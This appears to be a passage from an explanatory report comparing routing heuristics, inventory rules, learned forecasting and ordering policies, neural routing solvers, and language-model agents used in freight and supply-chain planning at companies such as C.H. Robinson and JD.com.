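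PyVRP began in 2021 as an offshoot of HGS-CVRP, and its 2024 version was a hybrid genetic search. The PyVRP documentation now describes a simpler method, iterated local search. It keeps one current plan, changes it just enough to escape a local optimum, and repairs it by local search. The repaired plan may then replace the current one, occasionally even if it is worse.

Researchers usually compare such programs on the X set, 100 artificial problems with 100 to 1,000 customers. Vidal ran eight heuristics on it, each on one processor core, for 4 to 40 minutes per problem, depending on the problem's size. Wouda and colleagues later gave PyVRP an equivalent amount of time. The table gives each program's extra distance relative to the best plan anyone had found, averaged over ten runs.

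| Program | Main method | Average over 100 problems | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools | guided local search | 4.01% | 8.62% |
| LKH-3 | Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun local search | 1.00% | 5.14% |
| PyVRP, genetic version | hybrid genetic search | 0.22% | 0.89% |
| SISR | ruin-and-recreate | 0.19% | 1.63% |
| HGS-CVRP | hybrid genetic search | 0.11% | 0.55% |

For a fleet whose best known routes total a million kilometers a year, these averages mean about 40,000 extra kilometers with OR-Tools and 1,100 with HGS-CVRP. Vidal designed HGS-CVRP, so his results call for some caution, but he ran most of its rivals on the same machine using their developers' own code. An early version of PyVRP also won the time-window track of the DIMACS challenge, held in 2021 and 2022, which supports his findings. His ranking depends on problem size, however. On the largest problem in the set, SISR came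 within 0.24 percent of the best known plan and HGS-CVRP within 0.54 percent.

OR-Tools looks poor here, but Vidal included it because companies often use it. It can handle many kinds of constraints, which may well matter more to a company than routes a few percent shorter on a problem with only one kind of constraint. He ran the tests in 2020, so the results don't cover later versions.

Delivery time windows make the problem harder. Wouda and colleagues gave PyVRP two hours for problems with 1,000 customers and time windows, and its plans were 0.40 percent longer than the best known. PyVRP's *Benchmarks* page lists a gap of 0.62 percent for the November 2024 version, and 1.01 percent for problems that also have several depots. Some of the increase from 0.40 to 0.62 percent may come from better reference plans, because the developers always compare with the latest best-known plans. The nearest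 evidence for the newer method, an iterated local search, comes from FILO, which is of the same type and averaged a gap of 0.20 percent on the X set in Vidal's test.

The best known plan may not be optimal, so distance from it isn't an optimality gap. This hardly matters on the X set, for which *The XL Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2026) reports proofs of optimality for 61 of the 100 problems and no new record on any of them since June 2021. It matters more on larger problems. CVRPLib, the public library of these test problems, has held a 30-day contest on 100 problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, and CVRPLib (2026) lists further records set since then. A heuristic within 0.2 percent of a record on one of these problems may be further than that from the optimum.

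The best programs in the DIMACS challenge all used classic techniques such as local search. Learned models have not displaced these techniques so far, and many of the neural routing solvers that Ba and colleagues tested did worse than the rule of always driving to the nearest unvisited customer.

### Rules for stock, parts and carriers

The distributor's purchasing system might have a rule to reorder at 40 cases (the reorder point) and fill up to 100 (the order-up-to level). The rule uses the stock position, which is the stock on hand plus the stock already on order. With 15 cases on the shelf and 20 on the way, the position is 35, so the system orders 65. If it counted only the 15 on the shelf, it would order again every day until the truck came.

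This rule is usually written $(s, S)$, here with $s = 40$ and $S = 100$. When the position $x$ is at or below $s$, the system orders $S - x$; otherwise it orders nothing. A planner might have chosen 40 to cover sales of 10 cases a day during a three-day delivery, plus 10 cases in reserve. The gap between the two levels keeps the system from placing many small orders, each with its own handling cost.

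When an extra order costs almost nothing, the company can drop the reorder point and refill to a fixed target every day. This is a base-stock policy. The target depends on how much worse it is to run out than to have stock left over. Suppose each case sold earns €4 and each case left overnight costs €1. The critical fractile is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so there should be enough stock to meet demand about 80 percent of the time. If daily demand has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, follows a bell curve and is independent from day to day, and orders take $L$ days to arrive, the textbook target is

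$$S = (L+1)\mu + z\sigma\sqrt{L+1},$$

where $z$ is 0.84 for a fractile of 0.8. With mean demand of 20, a standard deviation of 5 and a lead time of three days, the target is 80 + 8.4, or about 88 cases. At a stock position of 70, the system orders 18.

A capped base-stock policy also limits the size of each order. If the position is 30 after a busy spell, the plain policy would order 58 cases, but a policy capped at 25 would order only 25. The smaller order can be better because customers who found the shelf empty have probably bought their yogurt elsewhere, so a large order arriving three days later might sit unsold. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* that several papers treat the capped policy as the state of the art for products with lost sales and delivery delays. They describe base-stock and $(s, S)$ rules in general as widely deployed.

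Material requirements planning (MRP) applies the same kind of arithmetic to products made from parts. Suppose the distributor has to deliver 100 gift baskets on Friday, each with two jars of jam. It needs 200 jars and has 50 in stock, so it must order 150. Packing takes a day, so the jars must arrive by Thursday. If the supplier needs three days, the system places the order on Monday. It repeats the calculation for the baskets, the ribbon and any parts that are made from other parts. Basic MRP doesn't check whether anyone has time to pack 100 baskets on Thursday.

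A routing guide is a rule for choosing a carrier rather than a quantity. The software offers each load to a list of carriers in a fixed order. If the first nine refuse, it offers the load to the tenth, even if a carrier outside the list would have taken it for less.

### Why companies keep rules

Rules are fast. If each of Walmart's 4,700 stores stocked 50,000 products, the company would have 235 million stock positions to review. A reorder rule needs only a comparison and sometimes a subtraction for each one, so a computer can review them all in seconds. According to Baek and colleagues, planners generally don't need to optimize different items' stock together, so the company also loses little by treating products separately.

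Rules are also predictable. A supplier who knows the levels 40 and 100 can be sure every order will be for 60 to 100 cases. Route searches are less predictable. If one store adds two pallets to its order, the best new plan may send a different truck to six other stores. Drivers and store managers may dislike this even when it shortens the total distance driven.

Contracts are another reason to keep the routing guide's fixed order, even though it is crude. A carrier bids a low rate for a route because it expects to receive most of the loads, and the fixed order is part of what the shipper offers in return. If the shipper's software looked for a cheaper truck every morning, carriers would have less reason to offer those rates in advance.

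By law, drivers in the European Union must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and drivers in the United States must take 30 minutes after eight. Saving fuel doesn't excuse a company from these limits, so routing software has to treat them as constraints on the final plan, even if it treats capacity loosely during the search. The paid version of PyVRP plans breaks automatically under both sets of rules. Heuristics and rules often work together this way, with the rules determining which plans are allowed and the search choosing among them.

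### Who writes them, who can read them and how they fail

A purchasing clerk can write a reorder rule by typing two numbers. Specialists write routing heuristics, and the planners who use them supply only the orders, distances, costs and constraints. Some researchers have begun to use language models to write parts of the heuristics. Whether a specialist or a language model writes the heuristic, the planner controls the objective and the constraints but not how the program searches.

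A clerk can also reconstruct any decision a reorder rule has made. For example, the system ordered 65 cases because the inventory position was 35. HGS-CVRP is open source and has only six main settings, but nobody can explain in this way why it put store 14 on truck 3. That assignment results from thousands of random recombinations, and another run with different random numbers may put the store on truck 7. OR-Tools doesn't use random numbers in Vidal's setup, but its plan still depends on the order in which the data file lists the customers. A company can nevertheless check the finished plan without following the search, just as it can check a solver's plan.

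Because a heuristic gives no optimality gap, a company that relies on one may drive 5 percent farther than necessary for years without noticing. A heuristic can also miss a legal plan when one exists, so a dispatcher who gets no plan shouldn't conclude that the deliveries are impossible. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned solver found legal routes in cases with tight time windows where LKH-3 found none. The researchers were testing their own method, but anyone can verify that a route meets its time windows.

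Rules fail when circumstances change and the numbers in them stay the same. If sales double to 20 cases a day, the last 40 cases sell out in two days while delivery still takes three, so the shelf is empty for a day in every cycle. A lost shipment can be worse. If the order for 65 cases never arrives and nobody cancels it, the store sells its remaining 35 cases, but its stock position is still 65 because the missing cases count as on order. Since 65 is above the reorder point of 40, the system never orders again.

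The rule that Baek and colleagues tested couldn't detect lost orders either. They had 69 students manage the stock of three products with real sales histories. Students who chose the quantity after seeing the rule's recommendation scored 0.466 on a normalized profit scale, compared with 0.376 for the rule alone. Three products are a small sample, but the result suggests that people can improve on a simple rule when they notice facts the rule leaves out.

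## Learned forecasts and learned decision policies

Unlike a fixed reorder point, a learned model can adjust to a change in sales when it retrains on new data. If the model only forecasts demand, then a formula, a solver or a person still has to make the decision. A learned policy directly chooses what to order or which route to take.

### From a forecast to an order

A forecast of 100 units isn't enough to decide how many to order. If demand is equally likely to fall above or below 100, a store that orders 100 will run short about half the time. A probabilistic forecast gives the possible levels of demand and how likely each one is, often as a list of percentiles. Demand has a 90 percent chance of being at or below the 90th percentile.

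Suppose a store orders fresh lunches every morning and can't reorder during the day. Each lost sale costs it €9, and each leftover lunch costs it €1 after the evening discount. Its demand forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 lunches and a standard deviation of 20. This is an example of the newsvendor problem, named after a vendor who must buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

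The store can decide by asking whether one more lunch is worth ordering. If the extra lunch has probability $p$ of selling, it saves $9p$ on average and costs $1 - p$. It is worth ordering as long as $p$ is above 0.1. The store should therefore keep adding lunches until demand $D$ has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding the order $Q$:

$$P(D \le Q) = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9, \qquad Q = 100 + 1.28 \times 20 \approx 126.$$

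The same fraction, called the critical fractile, sets the target in a base-stock rule. An order of 126 lunches costs €35 a day in leftovers and lost sales combined, compared with €80 for an order of 100. The larger order may still look wasteful to the manager, because it leaves about 27 lunches unsold on an average day.

The forecast's spread matters as well as its mean. If the true standard deviation of demand is 40, the store should order 151 lunches, at an average cost of €70. A store that still orders 126 pays €88 on average, even though its forecast of mean demand is right.

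A model can learn a percentile directly from past demand. For the 90th percentile, the training program charges a forecast $q$ for its distance from actual demand $d$ as follows:

$$L(q,d) = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(d-q) & \text{if } d > q,\\ 0.1\,(q-d) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is called the pinball loss. Here it equals the store's cost divided by ten, so a model that minimizes it also learns what to order. Anyone who can bias the forecast can therefore change the order without editing the ordering formula.

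The sales records can understate demand even if no one tampers with them. If 130 customers want lunch and the store has only 100 lunches, the till records 100 sales. A model that treats sales as demand will forecast too low, the store will order too little, and the next day's records will seem to confirm the forecast. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the unrecorded demand or leave out the days when the store sold out.

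### How accurate the forecasts are

The best-known public test of retail forecasting is the M5 competition of 2020. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, and more than 5,000 teams forecast the following 28 days. The organizers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, reported that the winner's error was 22.4 percent lower than that of the best standard method they included for comparison. This was a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent days more weight. Only 7.5 percent of the teams beat that method.

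Most of the leading teams used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that fits a long series of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One model can learn from many products at once, so it can estimate the usual effect of a holiday or a price cut even for a product with a short history. But the gains were much smaller for single products in single stores, which is the level at which stores have to order, than for totals across stores.

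M5 teams trained their models on Walmart's data. Several companies have since released time-series models pretrained on a large collection of series, such as electricity use, road traffic and sales. These models can forecast a new series without further training. In October 2025, Amazon researchers reported that their model Chronos-2 had the best results among such models on three public collections of forecasting tasks. They were testing their own model, and the collections cover many fields besides retail. The M5 data are also public, so a pretrained model's training data may include the sales it is asked to forecast. A distributor would learn more by testing the model on the last few months of its own sales.

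### When a more accurate forecast leads to a worse decision

Companies usually combine forecasts and optimization through a method called predict-then-optimize. A model forecasts the unknown quantities, and a solver or formula then uses the forecasts as if they were certain. In the earlier example of two roads, the less accurate forecast led to the truck taking the cheaper road. A less accurate forecast can also lead to a cheaper ordering decision.

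Suppose demand for lunches is 80 on half the days and 120 on the other half, and the store orders whatever number the model forecasts. A constant forecast of 100 has a mean squared error of 400, compared with 800 for a forecast of 120. But the forecast of 100 costs the store €100 a day on average, mostly in lost sales, while the forecast of 120 costs €20.

The store can fix this by asking for the 90th percentile instead of the mean. Routing problems are harder, because the harm from an error on one road depends on the forecasts for all the others. Researchers measure this harm as regret, the extra cost of having planned with the forecast instead of the truth:

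$$R = c^{\top}x(\hat{c}) - c^{\top}x(c).$$

Here $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ is the forecast, and $x(\cdot)$ is the plan that the solver picks for a given list of costs. The two roads had true costs of 4 and 5, so the forecast of 5 and 4 has a regret of 1, and the forecast of 2 and 7 has a regret of 0.

Training a model to minimize regret directly is difficult because training works by small adjustments, and these usually don't change the regret. If the forecast for the first road falls from 5 to 4.5, the truck still takes the wrong road and the regret is still 1. The regret drops to zero only when the forecast falls below 4. Researchers therefore use substitute losses that fall gradually, but training may still require solving the planning problem repeatedly for each past case, which is slow if the problem is a large MIP.

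A model trained this way is also suited to only one decision. The forecast of 2 and 7 leads to the right road, but it would be useless for telling a customer when the truck will arrive. A company that uses one demand forecast for purchasing, staffing and truck bookings therefore has good reason to prefer the more accurate forecast.

### Learning how much to order

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, normally in a simulation. In a stock problem, the policy takes the current state as input: the stock on the shelf, the orders on their way and perhaps a demand forecast. It outputs a quantity to order, and the simulation then draws the day's demand and calculates the cost. Over many simulated days, the training program adjusts the policy so that choices that led to low total cost become more likely.

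A neural network is useful when there are too many states for exact calculation. Suppose a product's stock and the deliveries due on each of the next two days can each be anything from 0 to 100 cases. That gives about a million states, and a computer can work out the best order for each. With nine daily deliveries on their way, there are about 10^20 states. A neural network can still give an answer for every state, because it generalizes from the ones it was trained on.

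Gijsbrechts and colleagues tested this in 2022 on three inventory problems that researchers had long found hard: lost sales with delivery delays, ordering from a slow and a fast supplier, and stocking a warehouse together with the stores it serves. Their policies matched the best existing heuristics but generally did not beat them, and the initial tuning took a lot of computing. A company that already has a good heuristic would gain little from the method. It looks more attractive for problems with no known good heuristic, since the researchers had to change the settings only slightly between problems.

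Companies have also reported field results. In 2022, Madeka and colleagues at Amazon built a simulator from past data. They assumed that Amazon's orders don't affect what customers want, so they could use the same demand history to score orders that Amazon never placed. They reported that their policy did better than newsvendor methods in simulation and in real use. Qi and colleagues, working with JD.com, calculated in hindsight the best order for each past occasion and trained a network to reproduce it, which is supervised learning rather than trial and error. They reported lower costs in a field experiment. Both teams included people from the company concerned, and companies have little reason to publish failed trials, so these results show that learned ordering can work but not how often it does.

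### Learning to build a route

A neural routing solver is a learned policy that builds or changes routes. The first, from 2015, learned by copying solutions. Ba and colleagues point out that a model trained this way is unlikely to surpass the solver whose solutions it copies. In 2019, Kool, van Hoof and Welling published an influential alternative that used reinforcement learning and a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. By November 2025, Ba and colleagues had counted 344 neural routing methods.

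The 2019 model builds a plan one stop at a time. An encoder turns each customer's location and demand into a list of numbers, which also reflects where the other customers are. A decoder then gives each possible next stop a probability. The program rules out customers that a truck has already visited and those whose goods no longer fit, so the plan stays within the truck's capacity.

Training doesn't require solved examples. The program generates several plans for the same customers and compares each plan's length with a baseline, such as their average. If two plans are 50 and 54 km long, the average is 52 km, so training makes the choices behind the 50 km plan more likely and those behind the 54 km plan less likely. This can take a very large number of problems. To train a 2026 solver, Bi and colleagues generated 20,000 problems in each of 5,000 rounds, or 100 million in total.

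Other neural solvers start with a complete plan and learn to improve it. Some remove part of the plan and use the network to rebuild it, much like ruin-and-recreate. These solvers usually find better plans but take much longer.

### Neural solvers against LKH-3 and genetic search

Neural solvers look very good on the problems that researchers use most often, which have a single vehicle and customers placed uniformly at random. Ba and colleagues report that the solver ICAM produced routes 0.15 percent longer than those of LKH-3 for 100 customers and 1.6 percent longer for 1,000. GenSCO, which improves complete routes, came within 0.03 percent of LKH-3's route length for 1,000 customers in about the same time.

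But many of these solvers trained on the same kind of random problem, sometimes with a separate model for each size. So Ba and colleagues ran a second test on standard public problems with varied layouts, and allowed each solver only one trained model for all of them. For problems with limited truck capacity, the table shows the extra distance relative to the best known plan and the average time per problem.

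| Program | Under 1,000 customers | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid genetic search (HGS) | 0.29%, 111 s | 3.59%, 24 min | 7.86%, 115 min |
| AILS-II, an iterated local search | 0.57%, 134 s | 1.58%, 23 min | 1.58%, 94 min |
| ReLD, neural, builds a plan once | 4.10%, 0.4 s | 10.22%, 5 s | 11.27%, 29 s (solved 3 of 6) |
| L2R, neural, builds a plan once | 8.16%, 2.5 s | 11.62%, 24 s | 11.08%, 97 s |
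| SIL, neural, rebuilds parts of a plan | 21.38%, 22 min | 8.28%, 58 min | 7.40%, 71 min |
| Nearest unvisited customer | 21.17%, 0.03 s | 15.18%, 1 s | 11.80%, 15 s |

The two larger groups contain only five and six problems, so small differences there mean little. On the 99 smaller problems, classical programs clearly find much better plans, but the fastest neural solvers find a fair plan almost immediately.

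ReLD's result is better than it may look. These 99 problems belong to the X set. In Vidal's test on that set, OR-Tools did about as well as ReLD but took at least four minutes per problem. ReLD took less than a second, though on very different hardware. A dispatcher who needs a new plan while a driver waits might reasonably accept 4 percent. But the savings method is also very fast, and Ba and colleagues did not include it, so their test doesn't show that the dispatcher needs a neural network.

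Neural solvers did somewhat better on single round trips. One of them, DRHG, came within 0.10 percent of the best known routes on problems with fewer than 1,000 stops. It took 13 minutes on average, while LKH-3 found essentially the best known routes in 8 seconds.

The last column shows how much the result depends on which classical solver is used for comparison. SIL beat HGS on the largest problems, and in less time, but HGS is a poor choice for problems of this size. AILS-II came within 1.58 percent of the best known plans, while SIL was 7.40 percent away. A paper that compared only SIL and HGS could wrongly claim that neural solvers had overtaken the best classical method. Ba and colleagues complain that many papers on neural solvers make comparisons of this kind, or run the classical program with settings that suit small problems.

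Their own test also puts neural solvers at a disadvantage, because they switched off extra search and fine-tuning and used only models trained on evenly scattered customers. This is a fair test of whether a company could download a solver and use it on any problem, but it is less fair if the company would train the solver on its own deliveries.

Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that second case in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*. They created a fixed set of 200 to 10,000 customers and drew 100 of them for each training and test problem. The same addresses therefore recurred in new combinations, as they do in a distributor's planning system. The gap between the neural solvers and LKH-3 and HGS narrowed, and in some cases the neural solvers did better. In his interview with Hinkel, Winkenbach compares Cambridge's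 addresses, of which there are about 40,000, to the words of a language, and each day's route to a new sentence.

However, Thyssens and colleagues used artificial customers. *Beyond Solving* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026) points out that most tests of learned routing also measure distance in a straight line. On real roads, one-way streets can make a trip longer in one direction than in the other.

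### Constraints and running times

Tight delivery windows are difficult for a solver that picks one stop at a time. It should reject a stop if visiting it would make a later customer impossible to reach on time, but checking this for every remaining customer is NP-hard. Bi and colleagues let their solver, Construct-and-Refine, build routes that break some time windows. A second learned component then repairs the most promising routes in 20 steps or fewer. Training penalizes routes for late arrivals.

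On 10,000 artificial problems with 100 stops each, this neural solver failed to find a legal route in 0.02 percent of cases. Its routes were 0.15 percent longer than those of LKH-3, which failed in 0.13 percent of cases. The neural solver took 2.4 minutes for the whole set, and LKH-3 took 1.4 days. LKH-3 failed on 31 percent of the problems when limited to 27 minutes of search.

The neural solver's total works out to 14 milliseconds per problem, but the GPU achieves that average by working on many problems at once, so a company with a single route to plan shouldn't expect an answer that quickly. Batch totals are a fair measure for a parcel company that plans thousands of routes overnight, but a dispatcher with one broken-down truck needs to know how long one problem takes. The totals also leave out training, which a company might have to repeat when its constraints change.

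Bi and colleagues also tried problems that combined truck capacity, pickups, time windows and a limit on route length. With 100 customers, their solver's plans were 2.4 percent shorter than those of OR-Tools, and it solved 1,000 problems in 19 seconds, while OR-Tools took 3.5 hours. With 50 customers, its plans were 0.5 percent longer. These results are promising because realistic problems have many constraints. But OR-Tools was the only classical program in the comparison, and it did much worse than the best ones in Vidal's test of simpler problems.

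A company choosing a solver would learn most from a comparison that uses its own past orders and road times, gives every program as much time as the company's dispatchers have, and includes the best classical program for that problem size. None of these studies does all of this, so they don't settle which kind of solver such a company should use. They do show that neural solvers are faster but lose some solution quality, and that this loss tends to be larger on problems unlike those they were trained on.

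### The Amazon routing challenge

Amazon and MIT held a routing competition in 2021. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covered 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Contestants received 6,112 of these routes for training, which averaged 148 stops and about eight hours of work. The data included travel times between stops, package sizes, delivery windows and the order in which the driver visited the stops. Amazon labeled each route as high, medium or low quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. It kept the other 3,072 routes, all high quality, for the final test.

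Contestants had to predict the order in which an experienced driver had visited the stops, not find the shortest route. Amazon's software proposes a route, but drivers often depart from it because they know where they can park, when traffic is bad and which stops go well together. The organizers hoped to capture this knowledge. According to *Just Passing Through*, by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, the organizers also wanted contestants to use machine learning to "outperform traditional, optimization-driven operations research methods".

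The score was the product of two measures of how far a predicted route differed from the driver's. One used only the order of the stops, and the other also used the travel times between them. A perfect match scored 0, and lower scores were better. The competition drew 2,285 participants and 45 final submissions.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun, three specialists in traditional optimization, won the first prize of $100,000 and describe their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). They first calculated the fastest possible route through the stops of each of 1,107 high-quality training routes. An exact solver took 142 seconds on average, so it can be practical to prove that a single van's route is optimal, even with well over 100 stops. The drivers' routes took 12.9 percent longer than the optimum, or about 23 minutes more driving. The fastest routes scored 0.070, compared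 with 0.915 for random ones.

The team then looked for patterns in what the drivers did. Amazon divides each delivery area into small zones with names such as A-2.1D, and drivers mostly finished one zone before entering the next. They also tended to visit zones in the order of their names. One driver went up through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then back down through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C.

The program also took constraints from past routes. For each new route, it found the training route from the same depot with the most zones in common, and gave extra weight to high-quality routes. If the driver on that earlier route had visited zone A before zone B, the new route should visit them in the same order.

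| What the route should do, besides being fast | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0703 |
| Finish each zone before starting the next | 0.0485 |
| Also finish each group of zones with similar names | 0.0382 |
| Also follow the order of the zone names | 0.0278 |
| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.0205 |
| Also follow the order of zone groups in a similar past route | 0.0199 |

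The program then used iterated local search, replacing three or four legs of the route at a time and accepting a change only if it made the route faster without breaking the constraints any more than before. Finding the patterns in the training data took 109 seconds on one processor core, although the rules allowed 12 hours, enough to train a neural network.

The winning entry scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, and the next two scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. Cook and colleagues note that both of these teams also used optimization that kept the stops in a zone together. *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery* (Arslan and Abay, 2021) describes the third-placed entry, which was even simpler. It left travel times within a zone unchanged, multiplied those between closely related zones by 10, and multiplied those between other zones by 100. An ordinary genetic algorithm then looked for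 the fastest route using these altered times. The entry had no learning phase. Arslan and Abay had found the pattern themselves when they counted consecutive stops and saw that 85 percent were in the same zone.

The contest took place in 2021, and neural solvers have improved since. It still shows that a classical program can predict a driver's route well using only a few patterns from past routes, written as constraints. Most of the remaining error came from the order of the zones. When Cook and colleagues gave their program the driver's actual zone order, its score fell to 0.005.

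It is less clear whose behavior the program learned. Amazon devised the zones, and its software proposed the routes that drivers then changed, but Amazon didn't release those proposals. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have learned Amazon's planning process rather than the drivers' own knowledge.

A good score also didn't necessarily mean a good route. Winkenbach, one of the organizers, argues in the interview with Hinkel that a learned model can learn aims that companies find hard to write down, such as safety and convenience for the driver. But a model that copies past routes can also copy their faults. On the 1,107 routes, the drivers missed 647 delivery windows, only slightly fewer than a program that ignored the windows. Cook and colleagues tried adding the windows to their full set of constraints, but left them out after the score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215.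 It worsened because routes planned to meet the windows looked less like the drivers' routes.

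## Language-model agents in freight and planning

Routing programs and learned policies take their input as numbers in fixed fields, but many freight requests arrive by email. C.H. Robinson, an American broker that arranges transport for other companies, gets 15,000 emails a day asking it to ship something, according to LangChain (2025), which supplies software the broker uses to build agents. Some include handwritten notes on a PDF, and some leave out needed details. An email could wait up to four hours before an employee spent about seven minutes turning it into an order. Language-model agents now do much of this work.

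### From an email to a truck

Suppose the grocery distributor has one load too many and writes to a broker: "What would you charge to take 12 pallets of yogurt from our warehouse to store 14 tomorrow? They stop receiving at ten." To set a price, the broker needs two addresses, a date, a weight and a type of trailer. The broker has to work out the date from "tomorrow" and check the customer's records to find the addresses and learn that the yogurt needs a refrigerated trailer.

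A language model only produces text, so it can't look up an address or book a truck by itself. An ordinary program runs the model and gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model's output names a tool and its inputs, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. The program can also refuse a request or hold it until a person approves. An agent's write authority therefore depends on its tools and on these checks. For example, an agent can commit the company to a price if it has a tool that sends quotes, but not if it can only save drafts.

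C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI* (2026), a presentation, and C.H. Robinson's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, show how the company divides the work.

| Step | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Read the email and find the request, places, dates and goods | Language model |
| Calculate the price | Pricing engine made of statistical models |
| Send the quote | Agent, with no approval step |
| Enter an emailed order in the transportation management system | Agent, using a setup that staff maintain |
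| Pick a time for pickup or delivery | "Data science and AI", using a setup that staff maintain for each location |
| Find a truck | Software and staff, or a carrier that books the load online |
| Ask a carrier about a missed pickup | Agent, by phone, with staff for exceptions |

Staff choose a pricing strategy for each customer in advance and give feedback on the quotes afterward. The agent returns a quote in 32 seconds, which would leave little time for anyone to approve it. An order takes 90 seconds and an appointment a minute.

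The language model does a fairly small part of the work. The pricing engine also sends quotes directly into 44 other companies' planning and accounting systems, where there is no email to read. LangChain notes that customers who used C.H. Robinson's digital tools had been getting instant service for years. The language model mainly extends this older automation to customers who prefer email. Even so, the agents were creating about 5,500 orders a day by March 2025. At seven minutes each, that saves about 640 hours of work a day, consistent with the company's figure of more than 600.

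The division of labor also determines what kinds of errors occur. If the model misreads "12 pallets" as 12 tonnes, the pricing engine will correctly calculate the price of a 12-tonne load, but that price will be wrong for the actual shipment.

### Handing the plan to a solver

A solver needs a complete mathematical problem, not just the few inputs required for a price lookup. NVIDIA has published a design in which language-model agents write that problem and NVIDIA's solver, cuOpt, solves it. The design packages each planning task as a "skill", a set of instructions and tool descriptions that the agent loads when needed.

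In NVIDIA's design, a user might ask for a 12-week production and inventory plan that minimizes total cost and meets forecast demand at every distribution center. A coordinating agent divides the work among other agents. One can extract and check the data, another writes the mathematical model, and another passes the decisions, objective and constraints to the cuOpt solver. The language model then summarizes cuOpt's plan in plain language. The user can review the plan, ask for changes or send it directly to the systems that carry it out, so the company that installs the design has to choose whether to require approval. NVIDIA's demonstration uses made-up data.

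The solver does the search, but the language model decides what the solver searches for. Suppose the distributor asks for the cheapest way to cover two weeks of yogurt sales. The stores will take 100 cases in the first week and 140 in the second, the supplier can ship at most 120 cases a week, and storing a case for a week costs €0.50. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the cases bought each week, and the purchase price always the same, the problem is

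$$\min\; 0.5\,(x_1 - 100) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 \ge 100,\quad x_1 + x_2 = 240,\quad x_1, x_2 \le 120.$$

The best plan is to buy 120 cases each week and pay €10 for storage. If the agent leaves out the supplier's limit, the solver returns orders of 100 and 140 cases. This plan looks €10 cheaper because it needs no storage, but the supplier can't fill the second order. A program that checks the plan against the agent's own constraints will not find the error, so the checker needs an independently written list of constraints.

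A request in ordinary language can also leave out something the solver needs. If the stores wanted 160 cases in the second week, no plan could meet all the demand. The agent would have to report this or allow some lost sales. To allow them, it would need a cost for each lost sale, which the user never gave. A human analyst would also lack this cost, but would probably ask for it.

### Planning agents at JD.com

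*Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that JD.com uses for a less mathematical kind of planning. These agents are separate from the JD.com trial of a learned ordering policy. In the paper's worked example, an employee asks for the computer department's November sales plan.

The system first retrieves the department's written procedure for making such plans and classifies the request. A planning agent then writes a list of three tasks: analyze the department's sales, analyze the wider market, and draw up the plan. For the first task, another agent writes a database query that adds up sales, page views and users by month. A further agent analyzes the result by writing short pieces of Python code that each do one simple thing, such as filtering or sorting rows. It can also call JD.com's existing forecasting functions.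 After each task, the planning agent reads the result and revises the list.

The final answer is a sales target of about 120 million yuan, 15 percent above the previous period, to be reached by raising the department's holiday promotion budget by 150 percent. No step in the example calculates the 15 percent. The analysis describes growth over "several years" and lists competitor activity as a cause of sales, but the query covers only two years and has no data on competitors. The published example may have been shortened. But a language model can easily fill such gaps with plausible text, so a manager should be able to trace each number to a query or a calculation. The short pieces of code make this easier because staff can check them one at a time.

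These agents give staff reports and recommendations, including suggested order quantities. They don't plan vehicle routes, and Qi and colleagues don't describe them placing orders. After JD.com deployed them for replenishment decisions, weekly data work fell by about 40 percent and stock availability rose by 2 to 3 percent. The share of plans within 5 percent of the actual result "increased by 22%", which could mean a rise from 50 to 61 percent or from 50 to 72. The paper describes no comparison group, and several of its researchers work for the company, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the agents.

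### What C.H. Robinson's agents do without approval

C.H. Robinson claims much more autonomy for its Lean AI Planner, the software that coordinates its agents. C.H. Robinson (2026) states that the planner autonomously handles 92 percent of its fourth-party logistics (4PL) shipments, from creating the order to paying the carrier, including tendering, routing, delivery and problems in transit. In 4PL, a company runs a customer's transport operation on the customer's behalf.

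So the 92 percent doesn't refer to all of the roughly 37 million shipments that C.H. Robinson manages each year. The company's annual report doesn't give the number of 4PL shipments, but it puts "other logistics services", which include this business, at $224 million of the $2.59 billion in adjusted gross profits from transportation and logistics, or less than 9 percent.

"Autonomously" is also vague. C.H. Robinson's *Lean AI supply chain orchestration*, a post by Kass, describes technology that plans shipments, carries them out and resolves problems "without human intervention". The post includes shipments with changed orders and disrupted routes in the 92 percent. Neither the post nor the FreightWaves interview explains how the company counts a shipment that an employee looked at but didn't change, or helped with once. When C.H. Robinson launched the Planner in 2025, it described agents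 that automate routine tasks such as tracking and document processing. If the newer claim is accurate, the Planner has write authority over tenders and payments, which matter far more than tracking updates.

It isn't clear that a language model plans any routes. A full truckload typically goes from one pickup to one delivery, so there is no sequence of stops to optimize. "Routing" then mostly means choosing between truck and rail, picking a carrier and deciding which shipments should travel together. According to the annual report, a separate program, Navisphere Optimizer, makes these choices. It minimizes travel time and distance and selects the route, mode, carrier and day. The agents probably collect the inputs, call programs like this one and act on the answers, but the company doesn't say so explicitly.

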